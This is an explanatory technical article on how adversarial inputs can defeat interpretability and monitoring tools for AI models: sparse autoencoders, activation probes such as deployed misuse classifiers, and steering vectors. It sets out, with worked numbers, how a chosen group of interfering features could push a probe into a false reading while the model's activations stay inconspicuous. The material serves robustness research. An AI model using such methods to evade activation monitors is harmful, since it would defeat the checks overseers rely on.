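# Adversarial inputs that break feature sparsity and defeat interpretability tools

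## What do interpretability tools assume about a model's activations?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal states as well as its outputs. Some of its tools are already used outside research. Google DeepMind runs small classifiers on the internal states of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes these classifiers, which cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a second language model to check each request. They can also act before any objectionable text appears. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running such classifiers on live traffic, notes that the relevant signals exist while the model is still processing its input.

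Some people will want a tool in that position to fail. Most of the popular tools also rely on the assumption that, at any moment, the model is using only a few of the many features it can represent. Users choose the inputs, so they partly control whether this assumption holds.

### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Image models do the same for patches of a picture.

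A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is French, say, or that the sentence is a question. The working hypothesis in the field is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the case for the hypothesis while admitting that they had no settled definition of a feature. If it holds, an activation h is a weighted sum:

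h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ + b

Here fᵢ is the unit-length direction of feature i, aᵢ is the feature's strength (zero if absent), and b is a constant offset. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses this form with an "approximately equal" sign, and it is safer to read the equation as an approximation.

The number of features m can be far larger than the number of dimensions. This is called superposition, and it forces the feature directions to overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. For three equally important and equally rare features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart.

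A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which measures how far the activation extends that way. Any two of the triangle's three arrows have a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, it reads 1 and the other two read −½, so discarding negative readings gives exactly the right answer. If two features are on at strength 1, each reads 1 − ½ = ½, so the right features appear at half their strength. If all three are on at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no features were on.

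A more general ambiguity underlies this one. Adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so every point in the plane fits infinitely many combinations. Sparsity picks out the only one with no negative strengths and at least one feature switched off. Bricken and colleagues make the same point about real models, where a long list of strengths can be recovered from a short vector only because the list is mostly zeros.

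Spaces with thousands of dimensions are much roomier than a plane and hold enormous numbers of directions that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly is not quite, though, and the reading of feature i is

fᵢ · (h − b) = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every other feature j.

The sum on the right is interference, and only active features contribute to it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call a set of strengths k-sparse when at most k of them are non-zero. If k is small, the interference stays small and a threshold can remove it. How large k can be depends on the number of dimensions and the method used to read the features. Garg and colleagues also distinguish linear representation, where a model stores its features as a sum of directions, from linear accessibility, where a single dot product is enough to recover each feature. People often conflate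 the two, but a model can have linear representation without linear accessibility.

The sparsity comes mostly from the data. A match report, for example, rarely contains the subject matter of a chemistry patent. Bricken and colleagues describe superposition as arising when the useful features are sparse in the training data. The formula for h does not limit the number of non-zero strengths.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

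A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the whole list of strengths. It is a small network with two steps, an encoder that turns the activation into a code z and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(Eh + e)  and  ĥ = Dz + d

E and D are matrices, e and d are offsets, and the columns of D form the dictionary of directions. Researchers train all of these on a large sample of activations so that ĥ comes close to h while few entries of z are non-zero. The number of non-zero entries is called L0, and each entry is a latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use that word to keep the directions an SAE has learned apart from the features the model is supposed to have. Their SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models have between 16,000 and about a million latents, with a target L0 of 10 to 150. The function σ enforces the sparsity, and three versions of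 it are in common use:

- ReLU, in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, replaces negative numbers with zero: σ(u) = max(0, u).
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, sets u to zero unless it exceeds a positive threshold θ, which training fits separately for each latent.
- TopK, in the SAEs of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

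The choice affects what happens on a crowded activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced their threshold because the encoder's raw score for an absent feature is low but not always negative, so a plain ReLU lets some false positives through. Training fits the threshold to the amount of interference in ordinary activations. If an unusual input raises the interference, the threshold may no longer be high enough, and L0 may rise.

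TopK behaves differently because it fixes L0 in advance. An activation with five hundred active features would show the same number of latents as one with fifty, and whatever those latents could not capture would end up in the reconstruction error. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit across a batch of activations instead, so the count can vary between inputs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) points out that TopK also couples the latents to one another, whereas JumpReLU treats each separately. A strong but irrelevant latent can therefore prevent TopK from selecting a relevant one.

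A probe is less ambitious. It is a small classifier that looks for one chosen property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who gave linear probes their name, compared them to thermometers: researchers train them separately from the model, and taking a measurement does not disturb it. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has a weight vector w and an offset c, and its score for a text of n tokens is

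s = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ) / n + c

The system converts s to a number between 0 and 1 and raises a flag if the result passes a threshold.

Sparsity matters for a linear probe too, even though the probe has no dictionary or L0. Substituting the weighted sum for h into w · h gives a sum over every active feature, each contributing aᵢ(w · fᵢ). Training finds a w for which the unwanted contributions are small or cancel on the training examples, but it does not guarantee this for combinations of features that those examples did not contain.

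A steering vector changes an activation instead of reading it. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompt "Love" and on the prompt "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other to get a vector v, and added a multiple of v while the model was processing other text:

h ← h + αv

After this treatment, the model continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with a compliment. Later work usually averages the difference over many pairs of contrasting prompts, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does. The method relies on sparsity in two ways. The subtraction is meant to cancel everything except the target property, which is more likely to work when the prompts differ in few features. The addition then shifts the reading of every other feature j by α(v · fⱼ), and later layers have to filter out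 these small shifts. They have less margin to do so when the activation already carries a lot of interference.

### Average case and worst case

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen in order to produce an error, as opposed to one drawn from ordinary use. The distinction changes what counts as good performance. Average-case performance is the error rate over a sample of typical inputs, which is what nearly every benchmark measures. Worst-case performance is the largest error that any permitted input can cause. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write it for SAEs as

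maximise distance(z(x), z(x′)) over all x′ within ε edits of x

where x is the original text, an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, and the distance counts how many of the most active latents have changed.

A deliberately chosen edit can change a model's top latents far more than an ordinary one. When Li and colleagues had a language model swap one word for a synonym, about 70 per cent of the top latents stayed the same. When they searched for the single token that would disrupt the latents most, only 20 to 30 per cent did. Even 70 per cent is hardly reassuring, but an evaluation that used only synonyms would have badly understated how much the latents can change.

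Interference between features is a reason to expect such a gap. Suppose a feature is absent while twenty others are active at full strength, each overlapping with it by 0.05. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical false reading is about 0.22. If all twenty overlaps are positive, they add up to 1, the same reading the feature would give if it were present. A random sample of text will almost never contain the second case, but an attacker can search for it deliberately.

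Tools can also fail with no attacker present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes steering vectors that shift behaviour in the intended direction on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Tools can also fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Better probe designs fixed much of this problem, but they did not significantly reduce the success of people who adapted their attempts to the probe.

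How bad the worst case gets depends on what the attacker knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A member of the public using a chatbot can change the text and see the reply. Somebody attacking an openly released model may hold its weights as well, and the weights of its SAEs if the developer has published those, as Google has for Gemma 3. That person can compute how each change of wording moves each latent. Knowing the internals is still different from being able to edit them. Researchers sometimes alter activations directly to see how fragile a tool is, but a harmful activation is of little use to an attacker unless some text produces it, and Li and colleagues restrict themselves to text edits for roughly this reason. (Tampering with the tool itself is a separate danger, which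 *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines.)

### Whose error is it?

When an input produces a wrong result, the model may have made a mistake that the tool shows accurately. For example, if a doctored photograph of a cat leads an image model to answer "toaster", and the SAE shows toaster latents, the SAE is correctly describing what the model computed.

An adversarial input can also change the tool's reading while the model carries on as before. This is worse for anyone relying on the tool as a monitor, because nothing in the model's behaviour shows that the reading is false. Li and colleagues report something close to this. They trained probes on the model's own activations to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the edits that scrambled the SAE latents, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before.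 This is decent but coarse evidence that the model's representation survived, since one broad property can persist while finer ones change. The probes are also open to interference themselves.

The remaining possibility is that the input both disturbs the model's computation and moves the activation outside the range where the tool works. Superposition makes this plausible, because the model's later layers have to read overlapping features just as a probe does. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence in toy networks that superposition is linked to adversarial examples.

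An attacker might be able to choose an input that activates so many features at once, or a few that interfere so badly, that the readings become meaningless. Such activations are easy to construct on paper, as the example of three arrows in the plane shows. In a real model, the attacker can only produce them through the input, which passes through layers that have mostly learned to produce sparse activations.

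## How many features can be active before the readings go wrong?

The limit depends on the method used to read the features and on whether an attacker chose which ones are active. A tool can correctly read dozens of features that happen to occur together and still fail on a much smaller group that an attacker picked because their overlaps add up.

### What a linear reading contains

A probe for feature i has its own direction wᵢ, which can differ from the direction fᵢ in which the model stores the feature. Substituting the weighted sum for h into the probe's dot product gives

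wᵢ · (h − b) = aᵢ (wᵢ · fᵢ) + Σ aⱼ (wᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every other feature j.

Scaling wᵢ so that wᵢ · fᵢ = 1 makes the first term equal the true strength aᵢ, and the sum is the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term for the part of the activation that the weighted sum of features does not describe. Positive contributions raise the reading and can make an absent feature look present, while negative ones lower it and can hide a feature that is there.

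The overlaps in this formula are between probes and directions, not between two directions. Garg and colleagues give the example of a model that stores "cat" and "happy" in directions that are not perpendicular. A "cat" probe at right angles to the "happy" direction still reads "cat" perfectly. They also construct a set of features that can be read accurately even though their directions are all nearly parallel. This construction needs long vectors. When all the lengths are close to 1, each probe has to line up with its own feature's direction. In an SAE, the rows of the encoder act as probes and the columns of the decoder are the directions, so comparing the columns with one another is an incomplete check for interference.

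### What a threshold can remove

Most tools apply a threshold to their readings. The simplest is a ReLU with a negative bias, which subtracts a fixed amount from every reading and then sets any negative results to zero.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly when this succeeds. In one of its examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair of directions has an overlap of either 1/7 or −1/7. If any three features are active at strength 1, an absent feature reads at most 3/7, while an active one reads at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, because only the other two can lower its reading. Subtracting 1/2 from every reading and discarding the negative results therefore leaves the correct three features.

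With four features active, an absent feature can read 4/7 and a present one can read 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold is sure to separate them. The illustration has six active features and still reads correctly because the overlaps in that particular group partly cancel. All six read above 6/7, and no other feature does. These 50 directions can therefore carry some groups of six, but they are reliable only for groups of up to three.

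The same reasoning gives a test for any set of unit-length directions. For each feature i, add up its k largest positive overlaps with the other features and its k − 1 largest negative ones, ignoring the minus signs. A threshold that works for every group of up to k features exists only if this total is below 1 for every i. This condition is easy to compute, unlike many others in this area.

The test assumes that every active feature has strength 1. Real strengths vary, and one feature at strength 7 interferes as much as seven features at strength 1 with the same overlap, so a count of active features can understate the interference. As Shi and colleagues point out, the bias also lowers the genuine readings by the same amount. JumpReLU avoids this by leaving readings above the threshold unchanged, but no threshold works in the four-feature case.

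### How many dimensions the features need

A threshold treats each reading separately. A decoder that considers all the features together can do much better, and the mathematics of how much better is about twenty years old. It comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers long, mostly empty lists of numbers from a few measurements. If at most k of m features are active, a number of dimensions d of order

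k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every strength exactly. The best-known method, basis pursuit, looks at all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activation and takes the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This is a non-linear procedure, and it solves a fresh problem for each activation.

The guarantee requires the feature directions to satisfy a condition called restricted isometry. This means that every sufficiently sparse list of strengths, treated as a vector, has about the same length as the activation it produces. Suppose that two different lists, each with k non-zero entries, produced the same activation. Their difference would be a non-zero list with at most 2k non-zero entries, but it would produce an activation of zero, which the condition rules out. The activation therefore determines the list. This argument requires only that sparse lists not shrink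 too much, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses this weaker form of the condition.

Random directions satisfy restricted isometry with high probability, but widely spaced directions do not always satisfy it. The three arrows at 120 degrees are as far apart as three arrows in a plane can be, but they sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish all three features being on from all three being off.

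Exact recovery of every list also becomes impossible once more than about d/2 features can be active, whatever directions are chosen, if strengths can have either sign. This is because any d + 1 directions in d dimensions have some combination that sums to zero. Moving half the terms of that combination to the other side of the equation gives two different lists with the same activation.

Linear reading runs out of room much earlier. Garg and colleagues proved that if a single dot product per feature has to be accurate for every group of k active features, d must be at least of order

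(k² / log k) × log(m/k).

They also proved that order k² log m is enough, so the requirement is close to quadratic in k. The proof of the lower bound describes the groups of features on which linear reading fails.

The overlaps wᵢ · fⱼ form a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries are about 1, and accurate reading requires the others to be small. Every entry comes from vectors of d numbers, so the table has rank at most d, meaning that all its rows can be built by scaling and adding d suitably chosen rows. A table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has rank m, and Noga Alon showed in 2003 that a table close to this one must still have a high rank. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than ε/k, where ε is the largest error allowed.

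One interfering pair would not ruin a reading, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's result to every subset of m/(4k + 1) features and find that each must contain an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k different features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating k such features together moves the probe's reading by more than k × ε/k = ε.

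The limit still applies with a bias and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues extended the lower bound to features that are either on or off, each with its own threshold, and the bound covers any activation function that increases with its input. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, concludes that ordinary SAEs have the same limits as linear reading, because a ReLU or TopK encoder computes one dot product per latent before selecting which latents to keep.

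Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) evaluate the two formulas in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* for a million features with a hundred active at once. They get about 920 for k log(m/k) and about 20,000 for the quadratic expression. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions per layer, which is between the two values, so its features would be recoverable in principle but not by linear probes.

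These figures leave out the large constants in front of the formulas. Garg and colleagues use a construction to show that order k² log m dimensions are enough, but keeping its error below one half with a hundred active features would take over two million dimensions. That is enough to give each of the million features its own dimension. The lower bound also applies only when the allowed error exceeds √5 × k^1.5 / √m, which for these numbers is about 2.2, more than twice the full strength of a feature. The 20,000 is best taken as an illustration of growth. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first requirement and nearly quadruples the second.

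### Random groups and chosen groups

The quadratic requirement comes from the need for accurate readings on every possible group of k features. A group that arises by chance is much easier to read because its features' contributions partly cancel, as in the earlier example of twenty features.

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, with a random sign. If k active features are chosen independently of the probe, their overlaps with it typically add up to about √k × 1/√d = √(k/d) in magnitude, so keeping the total below a fixed tolerance requires d to grow in proportion to k. If someone chooses the features so that all the signs agree, the total is at least about k × 1/√d, and d has to grow in proportion to k². Both cases also include a factor of log m, where m is the total number of features, because the readings of all absent features have to stay low at once.

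Vompa's paper, from September 2026, makes the first half of this precise. Without other noise, all the readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ).

A bell-curve approximation to the interference closely matched the failure rates observed in simulations when failures were rare. The simulations used up to 24 active features and up to 4,096 features in total, with 40,000 trials per setting. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different setup, in which the directions are fixed and the active features are drawn at random. Their thresholded readings then tolerate on the order of d/log m active features, but only about √d for a worst-case group.

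The two papers treat different things as random, which matters for security. Vompa's theorem holds for "any arbitrary fixed support", meaning any group of active features, but its proof draws the directions at random after the group is fixed. A real model's directions are fixed once training ends, and an attacker who knows them can choose the group afterwards. The active features then depend on the directions, so neither this guarantee nor the one for randomly drawn features applies.

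A decoder can perform well on average and still fail completely on a particular combination of features. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is a₁ − a₂. A ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it is on alone. When both are on at equal strength, they cancel, and the decoder outputs zero for both. If each feature is on independently in 1 per cent of inputs, the decoder explains 99 per cent of the variance in each one. The failure affects only one input in ten thousand, but an attacker who controls the input can cause it deliberately.

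### A worked example

Suppose there are 65,536 features whose directions are random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Each probe equals its feature's direction, and one feature, the target, is absent. Two features typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016.

When a hundred other features are switched on at random, each at strength 1, their contributions to the target's reading typically add up to √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16. A false reading of 1, as high as if the target were fully present, would be 6.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a reading that high is less than one in ten billion.

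Now consider the case where the hundred active features are the ones that overlap most with a target feature that is absent. The overlaps follow a bell curve, and the top hundred out of 65,535 average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.051 each. They add up to a reading of about 5 for the target. This would be by far the strongest reading, since the active features would average about 1.25.

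Far fewer than a hundred active features can make the reading wrong. If features are activated in order of their overlap with the target, largest first, about nine bring the target's reading to one half and about 18 bring it to 1, even though the target is absent. The opposite error can also occur, because the 18 or so features that point most strongly away from the target would cancel its reading if it were present.

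If the active features are picked at random rather than chosen to cause errors, Vompa's formula allows 31 of them for the same directions. This assumes a tolerance of one half and a 99 per cent chance that all 65,536 readings succeed at once. The test for worst-case groups fails at nine active features for a typical target. The average-case theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantees nothing for these directions at this size, because its constants are too loose. If every pair of directions overlapped by the same amount, the worst-case limit would rise to about 33.

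Rescaling the activation does not change this comparison. Many language models normalise their activations to a fixed length, which, as Vompa notes, multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor.

The chosen group makes it unreliable to read each feature with one dot product, but it does not necessarily destroy any information. For a hundred active features out of 65,536, k log(m/k) is about 650, well below 4,096, so a decoder that solved for all the strengths together might still find the right hundred and leave the target at zero.

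### Real directions and real inputs

The directions in a trained model are not random. Shi and colleagues explain that features which rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little harm, since they seldom cancel each other. Features that often occur together may instead point in similar directions. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps a decoder when both are present, as they usually are. That help is missing in a text about Christmas in July. If training arranges features this way, the most damaging interference will be in combinations that ordinary text seldom contains, so a test on ordinary text is unlikely to find it.

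A real model could be easier or harder to attack than the random one, because the features nearest to a target tend to be related to it. An attacker can easily write a passage that activates several of them at once. But the tool's training data will have included many such passages, and its thresholds will have adjusted to them.

The Babel function measures the relevant overlaps by adding up a direction's largest overlaps with others in the same dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to SAEs for large vision models, measuring both whole dictionaries and the groups of latents that real images activate together. The two measurements gave opposite results for one design, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next. Measurements on ordinary inputs can therefore be a poor guide to the overlaps available to someone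 who chooses freely from the whole dictionary.

This calculation also requires the model's feature directions, which an SAE's dictionary only estimates. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features found by SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. That is more stability than many researchers expected, but the other 30 per cent or so depend on the size of the SAE. A group of features selected from one dictionary may therefore interfere less with a tool built on another.

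Finally, some input has to activate the chosen group of features. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that when a steering vector shifts a model's activations, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations. The main reason is that prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. If we choose an activation without starting from a prompt, there will nearly always be no prompt that produces it exactly.

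The theorem offers limited protection because a false reading does not require an exact match. Any activation that takes the reading over the threshold will do, and the theorem does not limit how close a prompt can come. Mishra and colleagues also used two methods to search for matching prompts in three openly released models, and the activations they found remained clearly distant from the steered ones. This is some evidence that prompts cannot easily imitate an arbitrary internal state, but the searches tried to match a whole steered activation, which is much harder than inflating one reading.

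### What a sparse autoencoder reports

When too many features are active, the symptoms depend on the SAE's design. A TopK SAE has a fixed L0, so its reconstruction error grows. Suppose the budget is 50 latents, the dictionary is perfect, and 100 nearly perpendicular features are active at equal strength. The 50 latents can account for about half of the activation's squared length, which leaves a reconstruction error of roughly 50 per cent. With 500 features active, they can account for about a tenth, and the error rises to roughly 90 per cent. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) observe that SAEs with a fixed budget often get worse when the level of sparsity changes after training.

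The table shows how fast L0 can rise with ReLU and JumpReLU. It uses the 65,536 random directions from the worked example, with randomly selected features active at strength 1 and every threshold set to one half.

| Features active | Typical interference | Absent features reported as present |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 45 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 770 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 3,600 |

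The SAE's accuracy would drop abruptly, from almost perfect at 50 active features to nearly four-fifths of the reported latents being false at 200. L0, the number of latents reported as active, would jump from 50 to nearly a thousand, which a monitor could easily detect. In some respects the calculation overstates the SAE's accuracy, since it assumes a perfect dictionary and ignores the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by using a fixed encoder instead of solving the sparse-coding problem separately for each input.

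A trained SAE may also miss features that are present. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues derived the solution that a standard SAE reaches and found that it recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Otherwise some features come out too weak, which can change which latent is strongest, and in severe cases they vanish. An activation with many active features could therefore lose genuine latents while gaining false ones, so L0 might rise less than the table suggests.

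A small group of chosen features produces hardly any signs of a problem. In the worked example, 18 well-chosen features at strength 1 would activate 18 genuine latents and the false target, giving an L0 of 19, which is within the target range of the SAEs for Gemma 3. The false latent would add a reconstruction error of about 7 per cent of the activation's squared length. Whether that stands out depends on the model and the SAE. In Vompa's tests on CLIP, an image model, TopK SAEs with 32 active latents left 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, so an extra 7 per cent could easily go unnoticed. In the language model Qwen3-4B they left only about 0.1 per cent, though a few very large activations may account for much of that apparent accuracy.

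## Do adversarial examples work by exploiting overlap between features?

In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers have studied such pictures for over a decade and still disagree about why they work. One proposed cause is interference from many features that the alteration activates slightly. If this is right, the standard methods for fooling image models already produce the kind of activation that is hardest to interpret with SAEs and probes.

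### The 2022 conjecture

Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between adversarial examples and superposition while studying toy networks that compress a list of features and then rebuild it. Without superposition, the rebuilt value of the first feature depends only on the first input, so its weights on the inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each ε comes from the first feature's overlap with another feature. An attacker can move the first output by slightly raising the inputs with positive weights and slightly lowering those with negative weights.

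Suppose 100 feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squares of one feature's 100 weights then add up to 100/20 = 5. The most damaging perturbation an attacker can make at a given length is proportional to those weights. Before any bias or ReLU, it moves that feature's output √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far as a perturbation of the same length that changes only the feature's own input.

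Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 10 per cent of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The usual method of finding attacks uses the gradient of the error, but in very sparse networks the ReLUs output zero so often that this gradient is usually zero. The researchers therefore had to calculate the attacks from the weights.

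They hesitated to extend the result to real networks because there were already good theories of adversarial examples that didn't involve superposition. But their idea would predict that robust models should perform worse, because they have to give up features, and should be easier to interpret. It would also predict that an attack on one model should work on another if the two have arranged their features in similar ways.

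### Small networks with known features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the conjecture on 30 toy networks, each compressing 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from always down to one input in ten, since rarer features lead to more superposition. They kept the 10 per cent limit and added a little noise to the input before each attack to work around the missing slopes.

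Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the networks had arranged their features in antipodal pairs, with two opposite features sharing each dimension. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. One likely factor is that an antipodal feature overlaps only with its opposite, and that overlap is negative, so activating another feature can't make it look present.

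They also mapped which features overlapped and marked the ones that a given input activated. Clean inputs activated a few features with little interference between them, while attacked inputs activated many interfering features. This is direct evidence that a small perturbation can break sparsity, at least in a toy network.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task that let them check whether each attack was genuine. An input contains evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after each perturbation by adding up the evidence again, and count only the attacks that changed the network's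 answer but not the correct one.

They also worked out the best possible attack for making the network output class k instead of class j. The network scores each class by taking the dot product of the activation with that class's direction, wⱼ or wₖ. Moving the activation along wₖ − wⱼ therefore raises class k's score relative to class j's as fast as possible. Each input number pushes the activation in a particular direction, so the best attack changes each number in proportion to the dot product of its direction with wₖ − wⱼ. This also changes the scores of unrelated classes whose directions overlap with wₖ − wⱼ.

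In an example with three classes in a plane, class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3, because its overlaps with the other two cancel. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the best attack changes the evidence for class 3 about 1.4 times as much as the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

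A standard search for adversarial examples found perturbations that closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored about zero. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the search follows the slope of the network's error, and in a linear network the formula for the best attack is essentially that slope, with or without superposition. Shi and colleagues say that the formula alone does not establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

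The experiments that varied superposition are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 75.8 per cent for four, 31.0 per cent for six and 11.1 per cent for eight. A five-dimensional network with the same four classes per dimension as the eight-class network did better, at 33.5 per cent. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

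Overlap between features may also explain why attacks transfer from one model to another. Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of network from different random starting points, varying which classes tended to occur together in the data. When the data linked every class to its neighbours, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement of features, and 98 per cent of the attacks designed for one network worked on another. Transfer dropped to 33 per cent when classes were linked only in pairs, which allowed the arrangements to differ more, and to 5 per cent when classes were independent. Rotating a whole arrangement leaves its overlaps unchanged, so two networks can be vulnerable to the same attack even if their activations look very different.

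### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The models had a bottleneck of two to ten dimensions just before the final layer. For each successful attack, the researchers measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared the changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the two classes directly involved because including them would have inflated the correlation. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", in line with the overlaps.

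| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted effects | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the interference account predicts. The same trend appeared on three other image collections and in two other kinds of network. But part of the high correlation at two dimensions comes from the set-up, because an activation that can move in only two dimensions has few ways of raising "car" above "truck", and the way it moves largely determines the effects on the other eight classes.

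The last column is a problem for the overlap explanation. Average overlap fell by four-fifths from the narrowest bottleneck to the widest, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. The widest model also kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack, about 15 per cent compared with 20 per cent for the narrowest.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out the explanation that narrow models are simply less capable. Accuracy on images with ordinary defects such as blur and noise rose from 50 to 77 per cent as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack hardly moved. Their point is fair, but the figures also show that overlap in the final layer did not limit these models' robustness to attack. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and they suggest that an attack will exploit whichever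 weakness needs the smallest perturbation. In the wide models, that weakness may be interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not vary, or something unrelated to interference. A weaker attack might also have revealed differences between models that this one nearly defeated.

Overlap in the final layer can also arise without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

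They also ran an exploratory test on CLIP, a much larger image model, replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them. If the attacks had worked through something the SAE's dictionary could not express, the reconstruction would have removed it and the model would have recovered. At three of the four layers they report, the model still got 98 or 99 per cent of the attacked images wrong. At the last layer it recovered on 11 per cent of them, but there the SAE also made it misclassify 14 per cent of the clean images. This suggests that the attacks worked mostly through directions in the dictionary, but it does not show that overlap between those directions caused the errors.

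### Other explanations

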